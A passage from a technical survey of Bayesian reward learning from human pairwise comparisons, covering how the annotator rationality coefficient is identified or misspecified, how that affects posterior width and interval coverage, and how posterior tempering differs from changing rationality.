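A modeller who doesn't know β might put a prior on it and average over its possible values, or marginalise, but this alone is of limited use. Suppose Δ and ln β have independent standard normal priors, and an unlimited number of votes splits exactly 70 to 30. The posterior then concentrates on the curve βΔ = 0.85, but not at a single point on it. The mean of Δ is 0.91 and its standard deviation is 0.51. Ten votes with β known to be 1 gave a standard deviation of 0.55, so even infinitely many votes with β unknown leave Δ only slightly less uncertain than ten votes with β known.

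Fixing the scale of the rewards makes it possible to estimate β. Suppose people judge answers on accuracy and readability, with weights w and 1 − w that add up to one. If one answer is a unit better on both criteria, the reward difference is w + (1 − w) = 1 whatever w is, so its share of the votes depends only on β. If it wins 88% of the time, β is 2. If an answer is instead one unit more accurate and one unit less readable, the reward difference is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. If that answer wins 73% of the time, then 2(2w − 1) = 1 and w = 0.75.

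This example also shows how much having to learn β widens the posterior. After a hundred votes of each kind, the curvature rule gives w a standard deviation of 0.056 if β is known and 0.068 if it isn't. With only ten votes of the first kind, the standard deviation with β unknown rises to about 0.13. The increase also depends on w. If people care equally about the two criteria, 2w − 1 is zero, and to first order uncertainty about β adds nothing, because zero divided by any β is still zero. Uncertainty about β mainly makes it harder to estimate how strongly people lean towards a criterion, and has less effect on identifying which one they lean towards.

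Liu and colleagues prove the general version for confidence intervals. In their model, the rationality coefficient is a function of the annotator's context, such as age or education. It is the sum of one known term and other terms with unknown weights. The known term fixes the scale; without it, rationality could not be told apart from the scale of the rewards. When they compute the variance of the reward estimate, they subtract the part of the information about the reward that a change in rationality could explain equally well. The variance is therefore at least as large as it would be if the rationality function were known.

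Across 2,000 simulated datasets of each size, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true parameters 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. Their average length fell from 2.5 to 1.3, which is still more than twice the largest true parameter. Half of the simulated annotators have a negative coefficient and tend to prefer the worse answer. The method still works because the known term identifies these annotators, but a real dataset rarely has such a term.

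Asking about single answers can also fix the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses the probability that an answer's perceived quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. With normal noise, each probability gives the distance from the mean reward to a threshold, in units of the noise's standard deviation. The two distances differ by the gap between the thresholds divided by the standard deviation. The gap is known, so the difference gives the standard deviation and then the mean. Options with known rewards could fix the scale in the same way.

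### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint that the weights add to one. Its method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), personalises a language model by blending several expert models, each trained for one quality such as coherence or vivid imagery. A user compares pairs of outputs, BPM infers how much weight the user gives each quality, and the posterior mean of those weights sets the proportions of the blend. The paper uses 29 experts for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories.

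The model has non-negative weights w that sum to one and a choice temperature τ = 1/β. For each pair, it divides the differences in quality scores by the largest of them, so no reward difference can exceed 1. A fixed τ = 1 would then keep every choice probability between 27% and 73%, which is one reason to learn τ. The division also discards how far apart two outputs are, which amounts to giving each pair its own rationality coefficient, lower for pairs that differ more.

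The likelihood depends only on the vector v = w/τ. Since the entries of w sum to one, the entries of v sum to 1/τ, so v determines both τ and w. Identifying v requires comparisons that vary in every direction, because the labels give no direct information about a combination of qualities that was the same for both outputs in every comparison. Ten comparisons can inform at most ten directions, while the 29 radiology weights can vary in 28 because they sum to one.

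The prior on w is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over proportions. The prior on ln τ is normal with mean ln 2 and standard deviation 1. At the median τ, a user picks the better output of the clearest possible pair only 62% of the time, and the central 95% of the prior covers users who do so from about 52% to 97% of the time. BPM draws w and τ jointly with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a Markov chain method that follows the slope of the log-posterior and ends each move when the path starts to turn back. Keeping only the w values from these draws gives a posterior for w that averages over the uncertainty about τ.

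Shen and colleagues tested the intervals on choices simulated from BPM's own model and prior. Nominal 90% intervals for v contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals based only on the prior did just as well, which is expected because the simulated users were drawn from that prior.

| Source of the interval for v | Coverage after 10 | Coverage after 25 | Mean width after 10 | Mean width after 25 |
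|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, ignoring the choices | 89.8% | 89.9% | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Posterior from BPM | 88.9% | 89.2% | 0.176 | 0.191 |
| Maximum likelihood, resampled | 53.1% | 61.6% | 11.1 | 9.0 |

The posterior intervals are slightly wider than the prior's. This may be because v is w divided by τ, so when the choices are consistent, the estimate of τ falls, which scales up both v and its uncertainty. The enormous widths in the last row seem to be another instance of the unanimous case. With so few comparisons and so many weights, a perfect fit is often possible, and without a prior, τ then approaches zero.

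Further simulations changed one assumption at a time, with 10, 25 or 100 comparisons. Halving the standard deviation of the prior on ln τ reduced the coverage for v to 79–89%, but left the coverage for w at 88–90%. So a poor prior on rationality made the intervals for the scale less reliable but had little effect on those for the trade-offs between qualities, much as in the two-criterion example. Making the prior on w twice as concentrated had a larger effect, reducing the coverage for w to 71–77%. Across all the settings, the intervals for w were 92–100% as wide as the prior's. With up to a hundred comparisons, the reported uncertainty about the weights therefore comes mostly from the prior, even though the same number of comparisons was enough for BPM's blends to beat an equal blend in 64–92% of decided comparisons.

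### A coefficient for each annotator or feature

Annotators differ in care and knowledge, so using a single β for all of them is a simplification. Barnett and colleagues gave each simulated teacher a known coefficient. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimated the coefficients together with the rewards. In their model, a coefficient of 1 describes an ideal crowdworker, 0 a spammer who clicks at random, and −1 an adversary who prefers the worse item.

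The algorithm alternates between estimating the workers' coefficients and estimating the rewards. Given the current rewards, a worker's coefficient is the sum of the reward differences between the items they chose and the items they rejected, divided by a weighted sum of the squared differences. If a worker clicks at random, the positive and negative differences roughly cancel, so their coefficient is near zero. The algorithm then uses the coefficients to solve for the rewards, and a worker whose coefficient is near zero has almost no influence on them.

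Because all workers judge the same rewards, the data show how reliable the workers are relative to each other, but not the common scale. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by rescaling the rewards after each iteration to have mean zero and root-mean-square one, and scaling the coefficients inversely. The sign is still undetermined, because reversing the signs of all the rewards and coefficients changes no probability. Something else must therefore rule out the possibility that most workers are adversaries. The method returns single best estimates, so a reward posterior computed with those coefficients plugged in leaves out the width that comes from uncertainty about them.

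If the rewards differ between groups, the groups' relative reliability can't be identified either. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of people with shared values, but its reward network also receives the group as an input. In principle the network could offset any temperature by rescaling that group's rewards, so the learned temperatures depend on whatever keeps the network from doing so.

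The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) objects that giving each annotator a single rationality coefficient keeps it the same in every context. Other researchers vary the coefficient with the situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists versions that depend on the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise, or the difficulty of the comparison, estimated from clues such as time spent and clicks.

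The finest division so far gives every feature its own coefficient in every question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that asks people to compare two movements, such as two ways of carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. The log-odds of the answer are a sum over features of a coefficient times a reward weight times the difference in that feature. Even fixing the length of the weight vector would not identify the coefficients, since each weight has its own multiplier. The robot tells the person which features to attend to and, rather than inferring the coefficients, sets them to a common positive value for those features and to zero for the rest.

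A coefficient of zero removes a feature from the likelihood, so the person's answer doesn't narrow the posterior over that feature's weight. If the person considers the feature anyway, the model attributes its influence to the features the robot asked about, and the posterior over those features' weights narrows around the wrong values.

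## What happens when the assumed rationality is wrong?

Few modellers measure how reliable their annotators are before choosing a rationality coefficient, β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often leaves β out, which sets it to 1, or picks one value by rule of thumb and uses it for every kind of feedback. Let β_a be the coefficient in the model and β_h the one that describes how people actually chose. As the previous section showed, a mismatch between the two changes only the unit of reward if nothing else fixes the scale, but it does more harm if the scale is fixed, for example by requiring the weight vector to have length one.

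### The posterior of a wrong model

Suppose a model has one unknown, θ, and no value of θ reproduces the annotators' choice probabilities exactly. As labels accumulate, the posterior still concentrates around a single value, the pseudo-true value θ*. This value gives the labels the highest average log-probability, with the average taken over the annotators' true choice probabilities. Equivalently, θ* minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true choice probabilities to the model's, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another.

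Write ℓ(θ) for the log-probability of one label under the model. Two averages describe what happens near θ*:

V = −E[ℓ″(θ*)], the average curvature, and J = E[ℓ′(θ*)²], the average squared slope.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior approaches a normal distribution with variance V⁻¹/n after n labels. The peak of the posterior, however, would vary from one dataset to the next with variance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich variance. (With several unknowns, V and J are matrices, so the order of the product matters.)

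The second formula comes from approximating the log-likelihood near θ* by a parabola. At θ*, the slopes of the n labels' log-likelihoods add up to a random total with mean zero and variance nJ, and their curvatures add up to about nV. A parabola with that slope and curvature peaks at a distance slope/curvature from θ*, so the variance of this distance is nJ/(nV)² = J/(nV²).

If the model is right, J equals V and the two variances agree, so a 95% credible interval contains the true value in about 95% of datasets. If the model is wrong, J can be larger or smaller than V, but the posterior variance is still V⁻¹/n. In a simple example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a modeller estimates the mean of normal data and assumes a standard deviation of 1. However much data the modeller collects, the nominal 95% interval covers the mean only 67% of the time if the actual standard deviation is 2, and 99.99%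 of the time if it is 0.5.

The review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) lists the theorem's main conditions: a single best value θ* away from the edge of the allowed range, finite and positive V and J, and a prior that is positive and continuous near θ*. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) extends the theorem to dependent data. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is smooth enough for these results. Reward models are most likely to violate the requirement that the number of labels, n, be large compared with the number of weights, because many have more weights than labels.

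### One unknown angle

The two-weight model shows what a wrong β does. Let the weight vector have length one, so that its angle θ is the only unknown, and let the two feature differences x of each pair be independent standard normal variables. Let w₀ be the true weight vector and θ₀ its angle. The true reward difference is then s = w₀·x. If t is the component of x perpendicular to w₀, then s and t are independent standard normal variables. An annotator prefers A with probability σ(β_h s), while the model assigns that choice a probability of σ(β_a w·x).

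Since ln σ(z) = z + ln σ(−z), each vote adds ln σ(−β_a w·x) to the log-likelihood, plus β_a w·x if it goes to A. The first term has the same average at every angle, because w·x is standard normal for every w of length one. In the second, w·x equals s·cos(θ − θ₀) plus a multiple of t, and t has no bearing on the vote. Integration by parts gives E[s·σ(β_h s)] = β_h g, where g is the average of σ′(β_h s) over standard normal s and σ′ = σ(1 − σ). The expected log-likelihood per vote is therefore

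constant + β_a β_h g · cos(θ − θ₀).

It peaks at the true angle for every positive β_a, so with enough data the model recovers the right direction however wrong its rationality coefficient is. The curvature at the peak is V = β_a β_h g, which makes the posterior variance

1/(n β_a β_h g).

For J, let y be 1 if the vote goes to A and 0 otherwise. The slope of one vote is β_a t(y − σ(β_a s)). Its average square is β_a²(g + D), where g comes from the randomness of the vote itself and D is the mean squared gap between the two choice curves, σ(β_h s) and σ(β_a s). Dividing J by nV² shows that the actual variance of the estimate exceeds the posterior variance by the factor

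(β_a/β_h)(1 + D/g).

When β_h = 1 and n = 400, g is 0.207. At β_a = 4, D is 0.044 and the factor is 4.85. The table gives standard deviations in degrees.

| β_a | Posterior standard deviation | Actual standard deviation | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.6° | 6.6° | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.9° | 6.4° | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3° | 6.3° | 95% |
| 2 | 4.5° | 6.5° | 82% |
| 4 | 3.2° | 6.9° | 63% |
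| 10 | 2.0° | 7.5° | 40% |

A wrong β_a barely affects the precision of the estimate itself. Its actual standard deviation rises to 6.9° as β_a approaches zero and to 7.9° as β_a grows without limit. In those limits, the peak of the likelihood coincides with Hsu and Mazumdar's low-β and middle-regime estimators, both of which estimate direction reasonably well.

The posterior width, by contrast, changes more than sixfold down the table. A modeller who assumes β_a = 4 and stops when the posterior standard deviation reaches 3.2° has an estimate whose actual uncertainty is 6.9°. Reducing that uncertainty to 3.2° would take about 1,900 comparisons instead of 400. Because n cancels in the factor, coverage stays near 63% however many labels the modeller collects.

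In the opposite case, the annotators never err, as in the Atari rankings that Brown and colleagues used, but the model assumes that they sometimes do. The same formulas give a posterior 1.8 times too wide at β_a = 1. The factor falls towards 1.6 as β_a grows and rises to 2.8 at β_a = 0.25. The Atari study had 66 labels for 64 weights, far too few for a large-sample result to apply. The formulas therefore suggest only that the study's choice of β worked against the narrowing caused by counting dependent pairs as independent.

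### When the centre moves too

Recovering the true direction depends on the features varying equally in every direction. Suppose instead that the first feature varies twice as much as the second (standard deviations of 2 and 1), and that people weigh them equally, so the true angle is 45°. The first term of the expected log-likelihood now changes with the angle. It penalises directions with large reward differences, and the penalty is too strong if β_a is too high. With β_h = 1, the posterior settles at 61° when β_a = 4, too far towards the feature that varies less, and at 21° when β_a = 0.25, too far towards the feature that varies more.

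After 400 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation is 1.9° with an assumed rationality of β_a = 4 and 9.5° with β_a = 0.25. The true angle is about eight standard deviations from the estimate in the first case and two and a half in the second. The lower value gives a less accurate estimate, but its posterior width understates the error less.

In the previous section's trade-off between accuracy and readability, the problem is instead that the interval is in the wrong place. The weights were w and 1 − w, with w = 0.75 and β_h = 2, and an answer one unit more accurate and one unit less readable won 73% of its votes. If the modeller assumes β_a = 4 and has votes only on pairs like this one, the equation 4(2w − 1) = 1 gives w = 0.625. After a hundred votes the standard deviation is 0.028, so the true weight is more than four standard deviations away. The model matches the observed vote share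 exactly, so J equals V and the interval has the right width for its pseudo-true value. Neither the theorem nor any correction to the width can therefore help. Assuming β_a = 1 would give w = 1, which would mean that people don't care about readability at all.

If the modeller leaves the length of the weight vector free and uses a weak prior, the posterior over the angle in the angle example has the right centre and width. The fitted length becomes β_h/β_a, so the two choice curves coincide and D is zero.

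In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how far, in general, an error in the model of the annotator can move the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotator's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and the best-fitting parameters.

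Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging result for continuous actions. For any dataset, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, yet the squared reward error exceeds half its largest possible value. They do this by putting a tall, very narrow spike in the person's action probabilities exactly where the observed actions lie. They consider such a person unrealistic. The construction is also much more limited when the person chooses between two options instead of from a continuous range of actions.

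The second theorem assumes that the log-probability of every choice curves downwards in the reward parameters at a rate of at least c, for both the person and the model. The expected squared reward error is then at most 2/c times the model error, averaged over the situations the person encounters. To see how tight this bound is, suppose a person chooses between two options with a true reward difference of 1 and β_h = 1. Restricting reward differences to the range from −1 to 1 gives c = 0.197. If β_a is 10% too high, the inferred difference is 0.91 and its squared error is 0.0083, just under the bound of 0.0098. If β_a is 4, the inferred difference is 0.25 and the squared error is 0.56, but the bound is 5.2, which is more than the largest error the range allows. The theorem therefore usefully limits the reward error for small mistakes in β, but not for a fourfold one.

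Hong and colleagues also simulated people who misjudged how their environment works or cared too little about the future. The reward error rose gradually with the model error. They then collected Lunar Lander games from ten human players and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from a near-optimal player towards this imitation, the reward error fell. They computed only best-fitting rewards, not posteriors, so their results concern the posterior's centre and don't show how its width changes.

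### Measuring β on a known reward

One remedy is to estimate how reliable the annotators are. Ghosal and colleagues did this by telling people which reward to pursue. When the reward differences are known, β is the only unknown in the likelihood of a choice, so the modeller can pick the β that makes the observed choices most probable.

Their test environment was a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours. A reward function assigned a number to each colour, and the four numbers formed a vector of length one, so rescaling the rewards could not compensate for a wrong β. They replaced the continuous space of such vectors with 1,000 points and computed the posterior at every point. Because this required no sampler, the assumed likelihood is the most likely source of error when inference goes wrong. However, 1,000 points spread evenly over a sphere in four dimensions lie roughly 15 degrees apart,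 so they can't represent a posterior much narrower than that.

The researchers fitted β for each simulated person using four random known rewards, with five questions for each reward. They then asked five questions about an unknown reward and compared the inferences made with the fitted β, the default β = 1 and the true β (the "oracle"). They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway along its path. They scored each inference by regret, the share of achievable reward (relative to random behaviour) that a system loses by optimising the posterior mean.

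When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, the default did clearly worse than the fitted value, which performed about as well as the oracle. When people were more reliable than β = 1, the default had about the same regret as the other two but a higher squared error in the reward vector. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the higher error to reward functions that differ by a constant but lead to the same behaviour. Averaging over a wide posterior on a sphere probably also contributes, because it produces a vector with a length much less than 1, which increases the squared error without changing which behaviour looks best.

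β appears in the likelihood only in the product βΔ, so the limit from the single-pair calculation applies with the roles of β and Δ reversed. The relative error in β is at least about 1.5/√n, or 34% for twenty comparisons, even if every comparison has the most informative reward difference. Ghosal and colleagues report a mean fitting error of 0.06 for comparisons. Twenty comparisons can't achieve that at β = 1, so the average presumably includes much smaller values of β. But even a rough estimate helps a good deal. In the angle example, a β_a that is 34% too high gives 91% coverage and one that is 34% too low gives 98%, compared with 63% for a fourfold overestimate.

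People also make errors that no value of β describes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases in demonstrations. A myopic person discounts later rewards too heavily, a person with "extremal" bias attends mostly to the most intense moments, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied a lot between reward functions, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. With myopia and extremal bias combined, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the improvement over the default is reasonably clear, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could be noise.

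*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β only for comparisons where a cognitive bias is suspected. A language model estimates the probability that a bias explains the annotator's choice, and a formula converts that probability into a β between 0 and 1 for that comparison. This limits the damage from a biased choice, but it treats a predictable error as noise. The posterior becomes wider, and it still leans towards the biased answer unless β falls to zero.

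Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small user study with seven participants. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the researchers fitted β on four rewards to infer the fifth. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the player's marker keep sliding when the player didn't press a key in time. The comparisons had no time limit. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and it helped most when the system also chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Fitting β did not significantly improve inference from comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost optimally. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the small p-values may overstate the evidence.

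Using the correct β helps active questioning because β affects both which question is chosen and how the answer is interpreted. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. The default of 1 undervalued the comparisons, and correcting β mattered most when choosing questions. In another, the model assumed 10 for everything, while the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

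This kind of calibration requires people to adopt someone else's reward, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside a game. People may also be more or less careful when the preferences are their own. Landolt and colleagues avoid the problem by using payments when β is unknown. Their planner attaches a different payment to each of the two options and, because the payments are known, can estimate each household's β from its choices. Their error bound for a utility difference has one part that shrinks with more preference questions and another that is proportional to the relative error in β. If the estimate of β is 10% off, the utilities stay about 10% off no matter how many more questions the planner asks at fixed payments.

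### Is it safer to guess low?

When a modeller can't calibrate the annotator's rationality, Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side, and they support this with three propositions.

Even if a person always chooses optimally, the true reward function is not always a maximum-likelihood estimate, although their first proposition claims that it is for every value of β_a. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the two options differ by one unit in the first feature only. An optimal person picks the option with more of that feature. At β_a = 1, the true weights give this choice a probability of 65%, but the weights (1, 0) give it 73%. The proof shows that the chosen option has the highest true reward, but not that the true reward function is the likeliest one. With many varied comparisons, the true reward function can become the likeliest, as the angle example shows, but only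 if the features vary evenly.

According to the second proposition, the posterior becomes more confident as β_a increases, meaning that it becomes more concentrated and its Shannon entropy falls. The proof covers β_a = 0, where the posterior equals the uniform prior, and the limit of infinite β_a, where the posterior keeps only the reward functions that rank the chosen option first. It doesn't show that entropy always falls as β_a increases between these extremes.

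After a single comparison on a full sphere of reward functions, raising the assumed rationality β_a narrows the posterior. Each reward function and its opposite share a fixed amount of posterior probability in the proportions σ(β_a|Δ|) and σ(−β_a|Δ|), so raising β_a makes each split more lopsided and lowers the entropy. With several comparisons, raising β_a can widen the posterior. Suppose the weights lie on a circle and five annotators all prefer the same option of one pair, with a feature difference of length one. The entropy is 1.84 at β_a = 0, falls to 1.02 at β_a = 2, and rises to 1.14 as β_a goes to infinity. At β_a = 2, five unanimous votes suggest that the option is much better, which is evidence against weights that make it only slightly better. At infinite β_a, the votes show only that it is better. The posterior for ten unanimous votes in the previous section also widened slightly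 at very high β.

If a person makes a choice that gives up δ in reward, the model assigns that choice a probability of at most e^(−β_a δ) under the true reward, where β_a is the assumed rationality. In a choice between two options, a mistake that gives up one unit of reward has a probability of 27% at β_a = 1 and 0.7% at β_a = 5. The main danger of setting β_a high is that a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function, especially when there are few labels.

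More recent evidence broadly points the same way. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and fitted their model to each one under all four assumed values. Over 30 random seeds, they measured how much less probability the learned policy placed on the best action than the demonstrator did. With little data, assuming a less rational demonstrator than the true one worked best. The pattern changed as the number of demonstrations rose from one to seven and fifteen, but overall they found it better to underestimate rationality slightly than to overestimate it. Their method uses a normal approximation to the posterior, which could account for some of the effect.

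Neither study tests whether the intervals have the right width. Regret depends on the posterior mean, which can point in the right direction even when the posterior is far too wide. In the angle example, the two fourfold errors misstate the uncertainty about equally. The interval is 2.2 times too narrow at β_a = 4 and 1.9 times too wide at β_a = 0.25.

A posterior that is too wide also causes problems. A modeller who collects labels until the posterior standard deviation reaches 6.3° needs 400 comparisons with the correct β but 1,600 with β_a = 0.25, by which point the actual error has fallen to 3.3°. A system that judges policies by the 5th percentile of their return will reject good policies whose lower bounds are too low, as the bound was for a Breakout policy that played well. Guessing β too low can also distort the posterior's centre more than guessing too high, as happened when one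 feature varied twice as much as the other.

Assuming low annotator rationality makes sense when labels are few, mistakes are likely and false certainty would be harmful. When labels are expensive or the features vary unevenly, this cautious default makes less sense, and even twenty comparisons with known rewards would be more useful.

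## Is tempering the posterior the same as changing the rationality?

A modeller who suspects that a posterior has the wrong width can raise it to a power instead of changing β. A power above one sharpens the posterior, and a power below one flattens it. Researchers usually report the inverse of the power, which they call a temperature. Changing the power and changing β usually have different effects on a reward posterior, but they are easy to confuse because 1/β is also a temperature.

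### Three temperatures

Suppose k of n annotators prefer A. A modeller can sharpen the posterior for Δ in three ways.

Rationality coefficient: prior(Δ) · σ(βΔ)^k · σ(−βΔ)^(n−k)

Likelihood power: prior(Δ) · [σ(Δ)^k · σ(−Δ)^(n−k)]^η

Cold posterior: [prior(Δ) · σ(Δ)^k · σ(−Δ)^(n−k)]^(1/T), with T below 1

For the seven-to-three vote, a likelihood power of η = 3 turns σ(Δ)⁷σ(−Δ)³ into σ(Δ)²¹σ(−Δ)⁹. This is the likelihood of 21 votes out of 30, so every vote counts three times. A cold posterior with T = 1/3 also triples the votes, but it sharpens the prior too. A flat prior stays flat, so in that case the likelihood power and the cold posterior give the same result.

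| Operation, flat prior | Mean of Δ | Standard deviation | Relative width | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 91% |
| β = 3 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 91% |
| η = 3 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 99% |

Setting the rationality β to 3 changes the unit of reward but not the posterior's relative width. Tempering the posterior with an exponent of η = 3 makes it much narrower while barely changing the estimate, even though the ten annotators have provided no more evidence.

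The last two operations give different results under a standard normal prior. The untempered posterior peaks at 0.58, and the curvature rule gives it a width of 0.55. Tempering at T = 1/3 multiplies the whole log-posterior by three, so the peak stays at 0.58 and the width falls to 0.32. Setting η = 3 instead gives the votes more weight relative to the prior, so the peak moves to 0.73, and the width is 0.36.

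### The missing normalisation

The powered likelihood looks as if it should be a Bradley–Terry likelihood with a larger β. It isn't, because the powered probabilities of the two possible votes no longer add up to one. At η = 3 and Δ = 0, each is 1/8 and their sum is 1/4. Dividing by the sum restores a proper probability:

σ(Δ)^η / [σ(Δ)^η + σ(−Δ)^η] = 1/(1 + e^(−ηΔ)) = σ(ηΔ).

Renormalising the tempered likelihood of each vote turns the power into a rationality coefficient. At η = 3, the normalising sum is smallest when the options are equal, so dividing by it raises the likelihood most near Δ = 0. Over ten votes, this favours Δ = 0 over Δ = 0.88 by a factor of about 63, so the posterior for β = 3 lies much closer to zero than the tempered posterior.

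Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) make the general point about classifiers in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, in response to Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov's claim that a cold posterior is just the ordinary posterior of a model with a modified likelihood. That claim overlooks a normalising constant that depends on the unknown weights. Wenzel and colleagues found that the claim can be rescued for T below 1 by assigning the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs, but they reject this as un-Bayesian because the modeller knows that the outcome is impossible.

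For votes at η = 3, the extra outcome has probability 3p(1 − p), where p = σ(Δ), which is the chance that three independent annotators don't all agree. The extra outcome could therefore represent pairs that were discarded because the annotators disagreed, and such curation is one proposed cause of cold posteriors. Powers below one leave no probability for an extra outcome, because the two powered probabilities sum to more than one. At η = 1/2 and Δ = 0, for example, they sum to 1.41.

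Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, shows that a tempered posterior is a valid Bayesian posterior under some other combination of likelihood and prior. For Bradley–Terry votes, that likelihood has a rationality coefficient of η, and that prior is the original prior multiplied by σ(Δ)^η + σ(−Δ)^η once for every vote. This new prior gets stronger with each additional annotator, however they vote, so it is hard to defend as a belief someone held before seeing the votes.

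In regression with normal noise, tempering the likelihood is exactly the same as changing the noise level. Raising a normal density to the power 1/T gives another normal density with T times the variance, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the mean. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes this equivalence for linear neural networks.

### Where the two adjustments nearly coincide

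The previous section's angle example behaves similarly. Its weight vector has length one, its feature differences are normally distributed, and its posterior precision (one over the variance) was nβ_aβ_h g. Multiplying the assumed coefficient β_a by k therefore multiplies the precision by k, just as tempering with a power of k does. The normalising sum still depends on the reward difference w·x, but w·x has the same distribution for every w of length one, so on average the sum is the same for every angle.

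In a single dataset the sum varies a little with the angle, so changing β_a shifts the estimate, while applying a power doesn't. With 400 comparisons and β_h = 1, both β_a = 4 and a power of 4 give a posterior standard deviation of 3.2°. The estimate's actual standard deviation is 6.9° with β_a = 4 and 6.3° with the power of 4, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true angle 63% and 67% of the time, respectively. A modeller who wrongly assumed β_a = 4 could raise coverage from 63% to about 92% by applying a power of 1/4.

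That repair works only if the features vary equally. When the first feature varied twice as much as the second, assuming β_a = 4 moved the posterior's centre from 45° to 61°. Raising the posterior to the power 1/4 would double its width to 3.8° but leave it centred at 61°, four standard deviations from the true value.

### The cold-posterior dispute

Most of the evidence about tempering comes from Bayesian neural networks that classify images and text. Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of two networks, one for CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) and one for IMDB film reviews (20,000 training reviews, positive or negative). Their sampler estimates the slope of the log-posterior from small batches and skips the accept-or-reject step of the Metropolis algorithm. On CIFAR-10, averaging the sampled networks' predictions at temperature T = 1 gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with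 92.2% for a single network trained normally. The sampled networks did much better below about T = 1/10, and they still beat normal training at T = 1/10,000. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.2.

This was awkward for Bayesians, because the ordinary posterior should predict best when the model is right. Wenzel and colleagues first looked for an error in the sampler. They drew small networks from the prior and used them to label artificial data, which ensured that the model was right, and T = 1 did best on those data. Their sampler also agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that simulates a particle rolling over the log-posterior and then accepts or rejects its endpoint. They then suspected the prior, which made typical networks assign nearly every image to the same few classes, but changing its variance didn't remove the effect.

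They thought the likelihood was probably not the cause because it works well in ordinary training. That argument is weak for questions about width, because multiplying the log-likelihood by three doesn't move its peak. A method that only looks for the peak would work equally well with a likelihood that is three times too flat.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of realistic size, using 512 specialised processors. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the sampled networks predicted better on both CIFAR-10 and IMDB than an ordinarily trained network or an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On IMDB they also tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with 40 samples at each setting, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood.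 In a smaller test on handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images was about the same at T = 1 and T = 0.001, but accuracy on images with added noise was much higher at T = 0.001.

For CIFAR-10, they used Wenzel and colleagues' code but switched off data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
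| Without augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped only with augmentation. This comparison used the faster sampler, so it isn't evidence that more accurate sampling removes the effect. Wenzel and colleagues had also tried a network without augmentation, and found 87.8% accuracy at T ≈ 0.02 against 87.1% at T = 1, with nearly equal log-likelihoods. Without augmentation, then, cooling hurt in the first comparison and helped slightly in the second, but neither showed the large gain seen with augmentation.

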